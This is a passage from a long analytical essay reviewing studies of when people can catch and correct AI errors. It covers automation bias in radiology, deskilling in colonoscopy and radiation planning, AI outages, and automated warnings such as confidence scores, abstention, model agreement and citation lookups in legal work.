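Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a statement was true. The human answer to each question was the most common answer among three people. Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and people on 62.5%. Where Sonnet was wrong, people were right only 36.7% of the time, so their error rate on those questions (h1) was about 63%.

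Replacing Sonnet with people on every question would have corrected its errors on 12.7% of questions and introduced new ones on 15.5%. Accuracy would have fallen slightly, even without counting the labor. Choosing the right source for each question would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources to find out when to use the human answer. The best-performing rule for each combination still averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source.

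The questions were chosen because both people and models often get them wrong, and the raters were online workers, not specialists. The error rates are therefore weak evidence about a law firm or a hospital. But setting h1 to 63% in the worked example reduces the value of the good warning from 2.0 to about 0.8 per item.

What people see before they take over also matters. When raters first saw Sonnet's three best answers in random order, their success on the questions it had got wrong fell to 20.6%. They did better on the questions it had got right, so their overall accuracy barely changed and would not have revealed the loss. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison does not prove the assistance caused the change. Still, it suggests that someone who edits the AI's draft has not taken over in the sense that gives h1 its lower value.

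Medical cases that an AI gets wrong can be nearly as hard for specialists. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, gave 40 written cases to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to 42 orthopaedic physicians. Claude got 36 (90%) right. Working alone, senior physicians averaged 59% and intermediate ones 42%. Most physicians in both groups also missed the four cases that Claude missed, so an alarm that flagged exactly those four would have sent them to people who mostly didn't know the answer either.

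An alarm might still have helped in one of the four cases. Claude's list of alternatives included the correct diagnosis, a rare disorder that restricts the growth of the chest, and most senior physicians chose that diagnosis after seeing the list. The physicians also had to work without reference books or further tests. In a hospital, a doctor who knows that a diagnosis is doubtful can order a test or call a specialist, and those options account for much of a fallback's value.

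The manual fallback works somewhat better on more ordinary cases. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five models, all now outdated, on 2,133 written cases. When a model's list of five diagnoses left out the correct one, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model.

An AI system's mistakes also overlap less with people's than with another AI system's. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested whether people and four models could recognise synthetic legal evidence, using 999 images. Correct answers correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between one model and another, but at only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. Shi and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction. A person is therefore a better fallback than a second model of similar accuracy, provided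 something indicates when the person should take over.

### Whether people beat the AI on average

The result without a signal also depends on whether the person or the AI makes fewer mistakes overall, which varies with the work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, it clearly outperformed people on decisions, but the two performed about equally on creative tasks such as writing. If the two perform equally well, a person who takes over without a signal does the work for no overall gain.

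People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation, but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone, by about a third. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a sharper division in the same researchers' 2024 analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

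This fits the model. People in such experiments can usually decide when to follow the AI, and if they can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, overriding a stronger system does more harm than good. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model of advice-taking. Even people who are poor at telling good advice from bad can do well by accepting most of it, if the AI is more accurate than they are. But the experiments are only an indirect test, since most participants saw the AI's advice while they worked and did not redo the job from scratch.

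Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved a limit on using confidence to decide between a person's answer and an AI system's on yes-or-no questions. Suppose both state how confident they are, and both are calibrated, so that each is right 90% of the time when 90% sure. Any fixed rule for combining their forecasts will in some situations do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless it essentially always follows the same one.

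A doctor's confidence can be accurate overall but badly wrong in the cases where somebody has to choose between the doctor and the AI. For example, a calibrated doctor who is 95% sure in each of 100 cases should be wrong in five. If the AI disagrees in ten cases, and those ten include all five errors, the doctor is right in only half of the disagreements despite being 95% sure in each.

The theorem allows one exception. A calibrated person who is completely certain is always right, so it is safe to let people override errors that are obvious to them. The theorem also describes the worst case, and many real combinations work well. Peng and colleagues note that organisations can do better by learning where each party tends to fail, but this requires past cases with known outcomes.

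### Outages and refusals

A manual fallback is easiest to justify when the AI stops working altogether. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, and Gemini users reported problems too. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, points out that switching to another provider, the usual backup plan, is little help when several fail at once. The alternatives were to wait or work without AI.

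*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes handover, in which people take over from a system that has failed or reached its limits, from error detection, in which they first have to recognise that its output is inadequate. An outage requires only handover, because nobody has to detect it. In the model, the hit rate for outages is 100% and there are no false alarms.

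An outage also interrupts easy and hard items alike, so in the example people get 5.8% of them wrong rather than 25%. Doing an item by hand then costs 7.8, with 2 for the work and 5.8 in expected errors. Waiting for the AI to come back costs 4 in expected errors plus the cost of the delay. The fallback is therefore worth using if the delay costs more than 3.8 per item, which is also the amount that blind takeover loses per item when the AI is running.

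A refusal is also a clear signal, but models tend to refuse harder questions. If a model declined exactly the questions it would have got wrong, people would face the 25% error rate. They would still gain a great deal by taking over, because the alternative is no answer.

Outages are common enough to matter. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* describes an analysis of four AI apps that counted the days when users reported more than ten times the usual number of problems with an app. There were 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, which the analysis attributes to Claude's rapid growth.

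A little evidence suggests that people can manage without AI for a while. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites a study of software developers on GitHub after Italy banned ChatGPT. Over a short period, the ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of their output, although they closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced developers improved. But these tools were new then, and most developers had learned to work without them, so the study is weak evidence about people who have relied on AI for years.

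A firm that copes well with an outage has shown that its staff can still do the work, but not that they would notice a wrong result on an ordinary day. Software can also turn an outage into a silent failure. In Wu's assistant, a script filled the gap left by a failed model and recorded the job as done.

### Errors discovered late

Office work has an advantage over a refinery, because a wrong document seldom does all its damage within seconds. Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog series applying Bainbridge's paper to AI agents, accepts this but doubts it helps as much as one might hope. Companies adopt AI to work faster, so they expect reviewers to understand its output faster than a person could have produced it. Many also keep their staff under constant pressure, and stress makes careful analysis harder. Some missed errors, such as a major security hole, are as serious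 as errors in a control room.

Time between an error and the harm it causes also helps only if someone questions the work during it. If a flawed contract sits in a drawer for a year, its owner has time to correct it but no reason to. When a colleague, an opponent or a customer raises a doubt while some of the damage can still be avoided, somebody has to be able to do the work properly.

Suppose half of the 40 wrong results are discovered late, with no false alarms, when 70% of the loss is still avoidable. People redo 20 items at a cost of 40 and get 15 of them right, which saves 15 × 70 = 1,050. The net gain is 1,010 per 1,000 items, compared with 1,460 if the same 20 errors had been discovered immediately. A late signal can therefore preserve much of the value of a manual fallback, which is probably the strongest argument for keeping one in law and in ordinary office work. If none of the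 loss is still avoidable, the 20 takeovers only add their cost of 40.

Whether it is worth checking for errors beforehand also depends on how much time an undetected error would waste. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who searches an AI draft for a mistake. In one example, finding a mistake takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours later. Checking then saves time overall if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. If a missed mistake wasted only one hour, because someone could easily fix it later, the same formula would give a threshold of 10%. A firm can reasonably skip checks on work that is easy to correct afterwards.

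Anyone deciding how much of an AI's work to check needs to know roughly how often it is wrong, and silent failures hide that. Lijo tested the effect of understating the error rate on an AI model that checked drafts, each containing nine figures from company filings. When the instructions understated the rate by a factor of ten, the model checked seven fewer figures per draft, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the drafts instead of none. People may react less sharply, but a reviewer who has never learned of an error they missed has similar reasons to check less.

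Some errors can't be corrected afterwards. Zöller and colleagues cite an estimate that diagnostic errors, most of them made without AI, cause 795,000 deaths and permanent disabilities a year in the United States. Leaked personal data can't be recalled either. In such work a late signal can't undo the harm, and a larger loss per error widens the gap in value between informed and blind takeover. If the loss from an error is 1,000 instead of 100 in the worked example, the good warning is worth about 21 per item, while people lose 20 on each item they take over blindly.

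## Whether manual skill can do the work of an alarm

The gain formula treats noticing an error (the hit rate d) and repairing it (the success rate 1 − h1) as separate. This fits a refinery, where the level sensor works equally well whoever is on shift, better than it fits a law office. A lawyer who has written fifty motions to dismiss reads an AI draft with an idea of what should come next and notices when a step is missing, using the same skill they would use to rewrite the motion. If this holds generally, people who can do the work manually can also tell when to take over, and the claim that a manual fallback is useless without an alarm is false for most knowledge work.

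Some earlier results fit this view. Experienced radiologists rejected most of GPT-4's wrong step-by-step diagnoses, and advanced programmers fixed more hidden defects than beginners did, though both groups of programmers were small. A stronger test is to give the same wrong advice to many people with different amounts of experience.

### Experienced readers and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed an AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

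| Experience | Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, gave the right category less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In the Radiological Society of North America's release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch called the effect on this group surprising, having expected wrong suggestions to mislead especially the less experienced readers.

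The three groups were within three percentage points of each other when the AI's suggestions were right, and the 26-point gap appeared only when the suggestions were wrong. A hospital whose AI is nearly always right could therefore hardly tell its veteran radiologists from its trainees by their everyday results.

The figures near 80% don't measure how well radiologists do without AI. Everyone in the experiment read the images with a suggestion, so we don't know how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly on their own. The figures also combine noticing a wrong suggestion with correcting it. A radiologist who distrusted the suggestion but then picked a different wrong category counts as a failure, so the hit rate for noticing may have been higher than 45.5%.

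In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with a commercial AI tool and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the tool had marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm.

Without AI, the three least experienced readers judged those vessels certainly clear in 19 of 30 readings, as did the three most experienced. With the false marks on the screen, the count fell to 7 for the least experienced readers and from 18 to 14 for the middle group, but stayed at 19 for the most experienced. The least experienced readers could therefore read these vessels as well as the most experienced when working alone, but that was not enough to make them trust their own reading over the tool's. With only three people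 in each group, this is weak evidence for any general rule. The tool also helped the least experienced readers, raising the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%.

### When the AI marks nothing

A reader can reject a false mark, but when the AI misses a cancer, nothing on the screen prompts a second look. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The researchers tracked the readers' eyes, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers looked at the missed cancers less often and for less time when the AI had marked nothing there.

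This result is the strongest evidence against the idea that skill works as an alarm. The readers found most of those cancers when they worked alone, but they didn't apply that skill where the AI was silent. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors. Still, the readers in Kim and colleagues' study described an attitude that would produce the same effect. Many assumed that the makers of a commercial tool must have tuned it to catch nearly everything, and worried little about what it might miss.

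### Better judgement or more distrust

Experience could also raise the hit rate by making people distrust everything an AI produces, but this is much less useful because they will reject more of its correct answers too. Studies of doctors do not settle how much experience matters here. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found mixed results in the ten studies of how experts and novices used AI advice. An earlier version of the review counted eleven such studies. Experts followed the advice less often than novices did in four of them, and the other seven found no clear relationship.

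Some experts seem to be merely harder to persuade. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer), experts were more likely than non-experts to switch from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI's suggestion was correct. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared the teaching decisions of experienced tutors with those of people who had never tutored. The novices followed the AI more, so its errors misled them more often, but they were also more accurate overall because the AI was usually right and the tutors sometimes rejected its correct advice.

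The radiology results look better. The most experienced readers in Dratsch and colleagues' study did slightly better than the others when the AI's suggestion was right, so they were not simply rejecting more suggestions, right or wrong. With AI, the most experienced readers in Kim and colleagues' study found 97% of the aneurysms, up from 94% without it, and correctly cleared 94% of the patients who had none, up from 88%. Neither increase was statistically significant, but there is no sign that resisting false marks made these readers less accurate.

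*EduPanel* (2026) gives both rates for one group of experts, who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and doubted 10% of the correct assessments. In the worked example of the gain formula, before subtracting the effort of reading, a reviewer with these rates would add about 0.61 per item, slightly more than the weak warning's 0.54. If 4% of the results were wrong, only about 15% of those the reviewer doubted would actually be wrong.

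People who doubt the AI's output do not always take over. Two of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said the legal risk would make them feel obliged to order follow-up examinations for an aneurysm the AI had marked, even if they did not believe it was there. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, made a similar point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. An expert who overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision, so agreeing can seem safer.

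### Colonoscopy without AI, before and after

A second difficulty is that skill can serve as an alarm only while people keep it, and Bainbridge had argued that operators lose skills they stop using. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, the study Tucker was commenting on, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss among doctors who search the bowel with a camera. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

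At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopy. They then used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

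The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. On days with AI the rate was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the same doctors had achieved before they had the tool, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's collection that the number of examinations nearly doubled at the same time, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. Poland had suspended its screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Osmani also doubted that doctors with such long experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits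 instead.

The data give further reasons for caution. Patients' median age was 62 in the first period and 59 in the second, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The analysis adjusted only for whether a patient was under 60. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which would also happen if those initial rates had been high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, although these were too rare for the study to rule out a moderate decline.

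In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a milder interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor who can rely on a tool to spot growths may put more effort into other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills people need when the tool is off or misleading. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that more trials are needed and describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses.

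A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no lasting loss. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

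| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The study doesn't rule out a modest loss among the experienced doctors, because their adjusted estimate is compatible with a fall to about 23% after AI. Pedersen and colleagues also mention a three-year study by Okumura in which detection rates without AI did not fall. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal.

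The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors did their examinations without AI in weeks when they were also using it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline disappears once the AI is gone. That would be good news for a hospital that gives up its AI tool, but it would help less with silent failures, because people usually take over from an AI during a working day on which they are using it.

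### A year in radiation oncology

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, describe something closer to a fading alarm. They spent a year in a North American hospital system that had introduced AI software for planning radiation treatment. The software proposes a dose plan that should destroy the tumour and spare healthy organs, and the staff review and adjust it. The study drew on 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which participants thought aloud as they worked. The 42 participants were doctors, medical physicists, hospital administrators and dosimetrists (who work out the dose plans).

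By the hospital's measures, the software made planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. After a few months, though, some staff became uneasy. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." In complex cases, this doctor used to sense at once that something was off in a plan, but now this happened less often. A physicist said that the AI's suggestions had all started to look right, even when they weren't perfect. A dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two.

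By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. In a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without the software. They were able to, but took longer than they used to.

This evidence is mostly self-reported. Ehsan and colleagues planted no errors and did not measure how many bad plans the staff caught at the start and end of the year, and the workshop exercise was informal. The participants also discussed their worries with one another, which may have made their reports more alike. The dosimetrists could at least observe their slower planning. The doctor's fading alarm is harder to assess, because someone who feels fewer doubts about plans may have lost some judgement or may be seeing better plans.

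### The double loss

If the same skill supports both noticing and repairing errors, losing it does more damage than losing either ability alone. In the worked example from the gain formula, suppose a skilled reviewer notices 60% of the AI's 40 errors in 1,000 items, repairs three quarters of those, and redoes 5% of the correct items, as before. Suppose the reviewer's abilities to notice and to repair errors then each decline by a third.

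| What has faded | Errors noticed | Errors repaired | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 18 | 1,416 |
| Repairing only | 24 | 12 | 816 |
| Noticing only | 16 | 12 | 832 |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 432 |

A decline of one third in each ability wipes out more than two thirds of the gain. A refinery that loses the same amount of skill stays in the second row, since its alarms keep sounding. (The table is generous, because it assumes that the reviewer still does the easy items as well as ever.)

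The decline is also hard to see from outside. Someone counting the reviewer's catches would see them fall from 24 to 16. That could mean the reviewer is getting worse, but it could equally mean that the AI now gets about 27 items wrong instead of 40 and the reviewer still notices 60% of them. A manager who has just paid for a new version of the software will probably prefer the second explanation. In the hospital that Ehsan and colleagues studied, one administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?"

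Reviewers are in no better position to judge. The programmers who missed hidden defects were nearly as confident as those who fixed them. A reviewer who is getting worse at noticing errors will have fewer doubts and may take this as a sign that the work is sound.

### People who never did the work by hand

All the doctors in the Polish study trained before they had AI. The next generation may train with it, and many writers expect those doctors to be worse at catching its mistakes. They state this more confidently than the evidence supports.

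Researchers have found that people with little experience follow wrong advice more often, as the least experienced radiologists did in both reading experiments. But those radiologists were beginners who had trained in the usual way, so their results show what happens before someone has learned the job. They may well improve with practice, with or without AI.

The less experienced doctors in Pedersen and colleagues' study come a little closer. They used AI early in their careers and were no worse without it afterwards. But after adjustment for differences between patients, they had not clearly improved either, even though an average of about 17 months passed between the first and last phases. AI may have slowed their learning, or they may have reached a plateau by then. These explanations can't be separated because the study had no group that trained without AI over the same months. Each doctor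 had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began.

The remaining claims are inferences. Ehsan and colleagues expect the harm to fall mainly on newer dosimetrists who never fully learned to plan by hand, but they did not test this. They did observe that less experienced staff sometimes felt too secure even in complex cases. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that law professors in Illinois found students who used chatbots more prone to critical errors. That finding concerns students' work with the tools, while the professors' warning that young lawyers could lose skills across the profession is a forecast. Two Israeli gastroenterologists, in another letter on the Polish study printed with van de Sande and colleagues' letter, fear that trainees will learn to look for the AI's marks instead of for growths. They also note that the training guidelines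 now in preparation rest on little evidence.

The inference is still reasonable. If noticing errors depends on knowing how the work should go, and people learn that by doing the work, then those who have never done it should notice fewer errors. They might be able to learn it another way, for example by reviewing thousands of AI drafts with an expert's corrections, but none of these studies addressed that possibility.

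Experienced people can be in the same position when they step outside their field. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, call this professional domain drift. A commercial lawyer who asks an AI for a tax calculation has the standing to sign off on the result and may feel able to judge it, but has never done such a calculation. They propose that the AI should give more warnings in fields where the user has declared little expertise. The models they tested mostly did this when instructed, but the study did not test whether the warnings help anyone notice an error.

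### Checking as a skill of its own

People can often check a task they couldn't do themselves, contrary to what the argument so far assumes. A clerk with no legal training can look up whether a cited case exists, and anyone can see that a bridge has fallen down. If checking is a separate skill that is easier than doing the task and can be taught on its own, then fading manual skill matters less, and people who never had it can still be good reviewers.

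Some of the best evidence for this comes from an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Programmers fixed nearly twice as many hidden defects once they had learned which of their first solutions were wrong. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but they can hardly have become much better at Python in so short a time.

Better support from the AI can also help people who receive no training. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the model's answers got 48.5% right. Those who also saw an explanation written by a language model got 72.5% right, more than the model's 60%. They accepted 89.2% of the model's correct answers and found the right answer in 47.5% of the cases where the model was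 wrong.

That gain is impressive, but it doesn't quite show that checking an answer is a separate skill from working one out. A recovery counted only if the participant gave the right answer, so these people could evidently solve the questions. The explanation may have shown them where the model's reasoning went wrong, which helps only someone who can follow the reasoning. Physicians who read a model's reasoning about rare blood diseases, a subject few of them knew well, got no such benefit.

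*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines why attempts to teach people where a language model tends to fail, so that they know when not to rely on it, have had disappointing results. It argues that the usual measure, people's accuracy when they work with the model, may partly explain them. Someone can correctly recognise that the model can't handle a question and still answer it wrongly because they can't solve it either. Judged by accuracy, the teaching then seems to have failed, even though the person has learned to notice the error. The paper compares accuracy with a different measure in a user study and concludes that such teaching could still reduce overreliance. The teaching can work only if the model's errors fall into a few large groups that people can remember.

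General training in AI is less convincing as a safeguard. The physicians in Pakistan had taken an AI course, and wrong advice still misled them. *Augmentation or erosion?* rightly adds that the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but not enough. Experience on the job may not teach physicians to recognize wrong advice either, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that they struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

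A medical physicist in Ehsan and colleagues' study found an exercise that takes less work than making a plan. Each week the team tried to predict the software's plan before running it, and whoever came closest won a coffee. Predicting the plan forced them to form an expectation they could compare with the result, but nobody measured whether this helped them catch errors.

How well people can check work without the skill to do it themselves seems to depend on the kind of error. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that a doctor can easily check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it, while checking a diagnosis in a difficult case takes much the same reasoning as making one. The review presents this as a hypothesis, but legal citations show the same difference, since looking up a case reveals whether it was invented but not whether it was misread.

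A firm could therefore have clerks do the lookups and pass anything suspicious to a few experienced lawyers. This protects the quality of recovery, because skilled people redo the work. But the lookups would not expose a misread precedent, so the experienced lawyers would see it only if they read the brief anyway.

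## Whether software can supply the missing warning

A program can look up citations faster and more cheaply than a clerk. If software could also determine whether a cited case supports an argument, or detect when another model's answer is a guess, it would provide the signal for human takeover that office work lacks. Developers have tried several kinds of automated warning, which use different information and fail in different ways.

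| Alarm | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | A question and the model's answer | A probability that the answer is right | Models can be very confident in wrong answers |
| Abstention | A question, with permission to decline | An answer, or "none of these" | Cautious models also decline questions they could answer |
| Agreement | Answers from two models | Same or different | Both models can make the same mistake |
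| Lookup | A claim and a source | Found, not found, or a passage to compare | The source may be incomplete, or the claim may need interpretation |
| Formal check | A formula, program or proof | Pass or fail | Someone has to translate the claim into a form a machine can check |

### Confidence

The simplest way to get a warning is to ask the model how sure it is. Demir tried this on 1,000 of the questions about court decisions, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. When none of the listed decisions was right, the model still picked one 60% of the time, and its stated confidence in those picks averaged 91%.

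The model's stated confidence was still of some use. When Demir treated every answer below 90% confidence as an abstention, wrong picks fell to about the same level as with a more elaborate safeguard. The model evidently tended to state lower confidence when it was wrong, but the percentages were badly distorted. Demir needed questions with known answers to find the right cut-off, and a firm that rarely discovers its errors has few such questions.

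Decision models, a newer kind of system built on language models, directly compute a probability for each option instead of returning text. The company TypeSafe released the first one, Jev, in September 2026. On the same questions, the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.29 for GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models. Demir also measured how well four decision models separated questions with a right answer from questions without one. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.89, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

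Good calibration alone does not make a good alarm. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model that a firm could run on its own computer, to imitate Jev's probabilities. Its calibration error fell from 0.504 to 0.025, lower than Jev's own, but it also learned Jev's mistakes and still picked a decision in 31% of the questions where none was right.

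Calibration can also fail when the input changes. Demir cites one study in which rewording a question changed these models' calibration, and another in which Jev's confidence stayed high when the input contained nothing relevant to the answer. The second problem is more serious for a takeover trigger, because a person most needs a warning when the information is missing.

### Abstention

Demir's main experiment let each model answer "none of these". In one question, a court had cited *In re Bernal* in refusing to introduce a remedy that looked better only in hindsight. Demir replaced the description of what *Bernal* decided with a similar-sounding sentence from another case. All six ordinary language models chose the replacement, while three of the four decision models correctly chose "none".

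A model that declines more often catches more of these cases, but it also declines more questions it could have answered. The last column below is a calculation from the two before it. It shows how often "none" would be the right answer when a model gives it, if the correct decision were missing in one question out of 20. (In Demir's test it was missing in 31% of them.)

| Model | Picks a decision when none is right | Declines when one is right | Justified "none" answers at 1 in 20 |
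|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 30% | 26% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% | 44% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | 57% | 2% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% | 3% | 28% |

Jev has the best hit rate of the ten models Demir tested, but at this base rate about seven out of eight of its warnings would be false. Perplexity's pplx-decider misses more than half of the cases, but more than half of its warnings would point to a real problem. A lawyer is therefore likely to keep following up pplx-decider's warnings, but might stop following up Jev's after a week.

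According to Demir, the ordinary models seldom decline to answer because of the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues described. The results are consistent with that explanation but do not test it.

### Agreement between two models

Another approach is to accept an answer only if a second model gives the same one, and to send the rest to a person. Demir tried this with Gemini 3.8 Flash and pplx-decider on 3,720 questions.

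| | Gemini alone | Only when both agree |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Unnecessary reviews | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| Correct outcomes | 78.5% | 78.0% |

The rule halves the number of wrong citations and adds about 1% to the cost of running the models. The main burden is on people's time, with slightly more than one extra unnecessary review for each wrong citation avoided. Demir's definition slightly inflates this figure because it counts a review as unnecessary whenever the right decision was on the list, even if Gemini had picked a different one and the review prevented an error.

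Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on a number Demir calls k, which is how many unnecessary reviews are as bad as one wrong citation. The penalty for a policy is

k × (wrong citations) + (unnecessary reviews)

If a wrong citation is k times as bad as a needless lookup, the agreement rule has the lower penalty when 9.4k + 12.7 is less than 18.4k + 3.0, which is when k is above about 1.1. At k = 5, the rule lowers the penalty from 95 to about 60. At k = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models cut wrong citations to about 2% or less, but it sent more than half of the questions to a person, so a firm would still have to do much of the work itself.

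The same number, k, sets the threshold for a confidence alarm. Suppose a well-calibrated model puts the chance that an answer is wrong at p. Accepting the answer has an expected loss of k × p, and reviewing it has an expected loss of about 1 − p, the chance that the review was unnecessary. Review is therefore better when p is above 1/(k + 1), which is 50% for k = 1, 17% for k = 5 and 9% for k = 10. Demir knows of no measurement of k for legal research, and argues that the lawyer or firm should choose it, not the company that sells the tool. A lawyer filing an appeal may reasonably want a much higher k than one making notes for a first meeting.

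In the 9.4% of wrong citations that remain, both models chose the same wrong answer. Based on their separate error rates, this would have happened in at most about 7.5% of questions if the models made their mistakes independently. The models therefore share some weaknesses, and a lawyer who saw them agree on a wrong citation would probably feel more confident in it.

### Looking up citations

A lookup brings in outside information, so it is the closest software equivalent to the refinery's level sensor. Legal work will need lookups for some time yet, because better models have not reliably stopped inventing cases. When Liu and colleagues compared eight versions of ChatGPT, GPT-5.1 had a higher share of fake citations than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.001). All eight were the default for free users when they were released, and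 the series ends in late 2025, so the comparison does not show how often the best paid models invent citations now.

The Princeton researchers assembled 1,300 short excerpts to test whether AI can find such errors. They took 1,000 from briefs filed with federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of those. They might attach the reference for *Cinel v. Connick* to the name *Boone v. Vinson*, change a page reference from 514 to 511, or replace a word or two in a quotation. The other 300 excerpts were language models' statements about what a case had decided, and 258 of these were wrong. Altogether, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations were wrong.

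An agent built on GPT-5 had the highest hit rate, finding 84.4% of the errors in the 390 excerpts set aside for testing, compared with 58.2% for GPT-5 without the agent's tools. The agent could search CourtListener (a free database of court opinions) and the web, open an opinion, look for a passage in it and keep notes on its findings. It could take up to 30 steps per excerpt and took about 15 on average. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Opus 4.8 model.

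| Error | Found by the GPT-5 agent | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
| The quotation differs from the original | 95% | 72% |
| The case does not support the claim | 83% | 66% |
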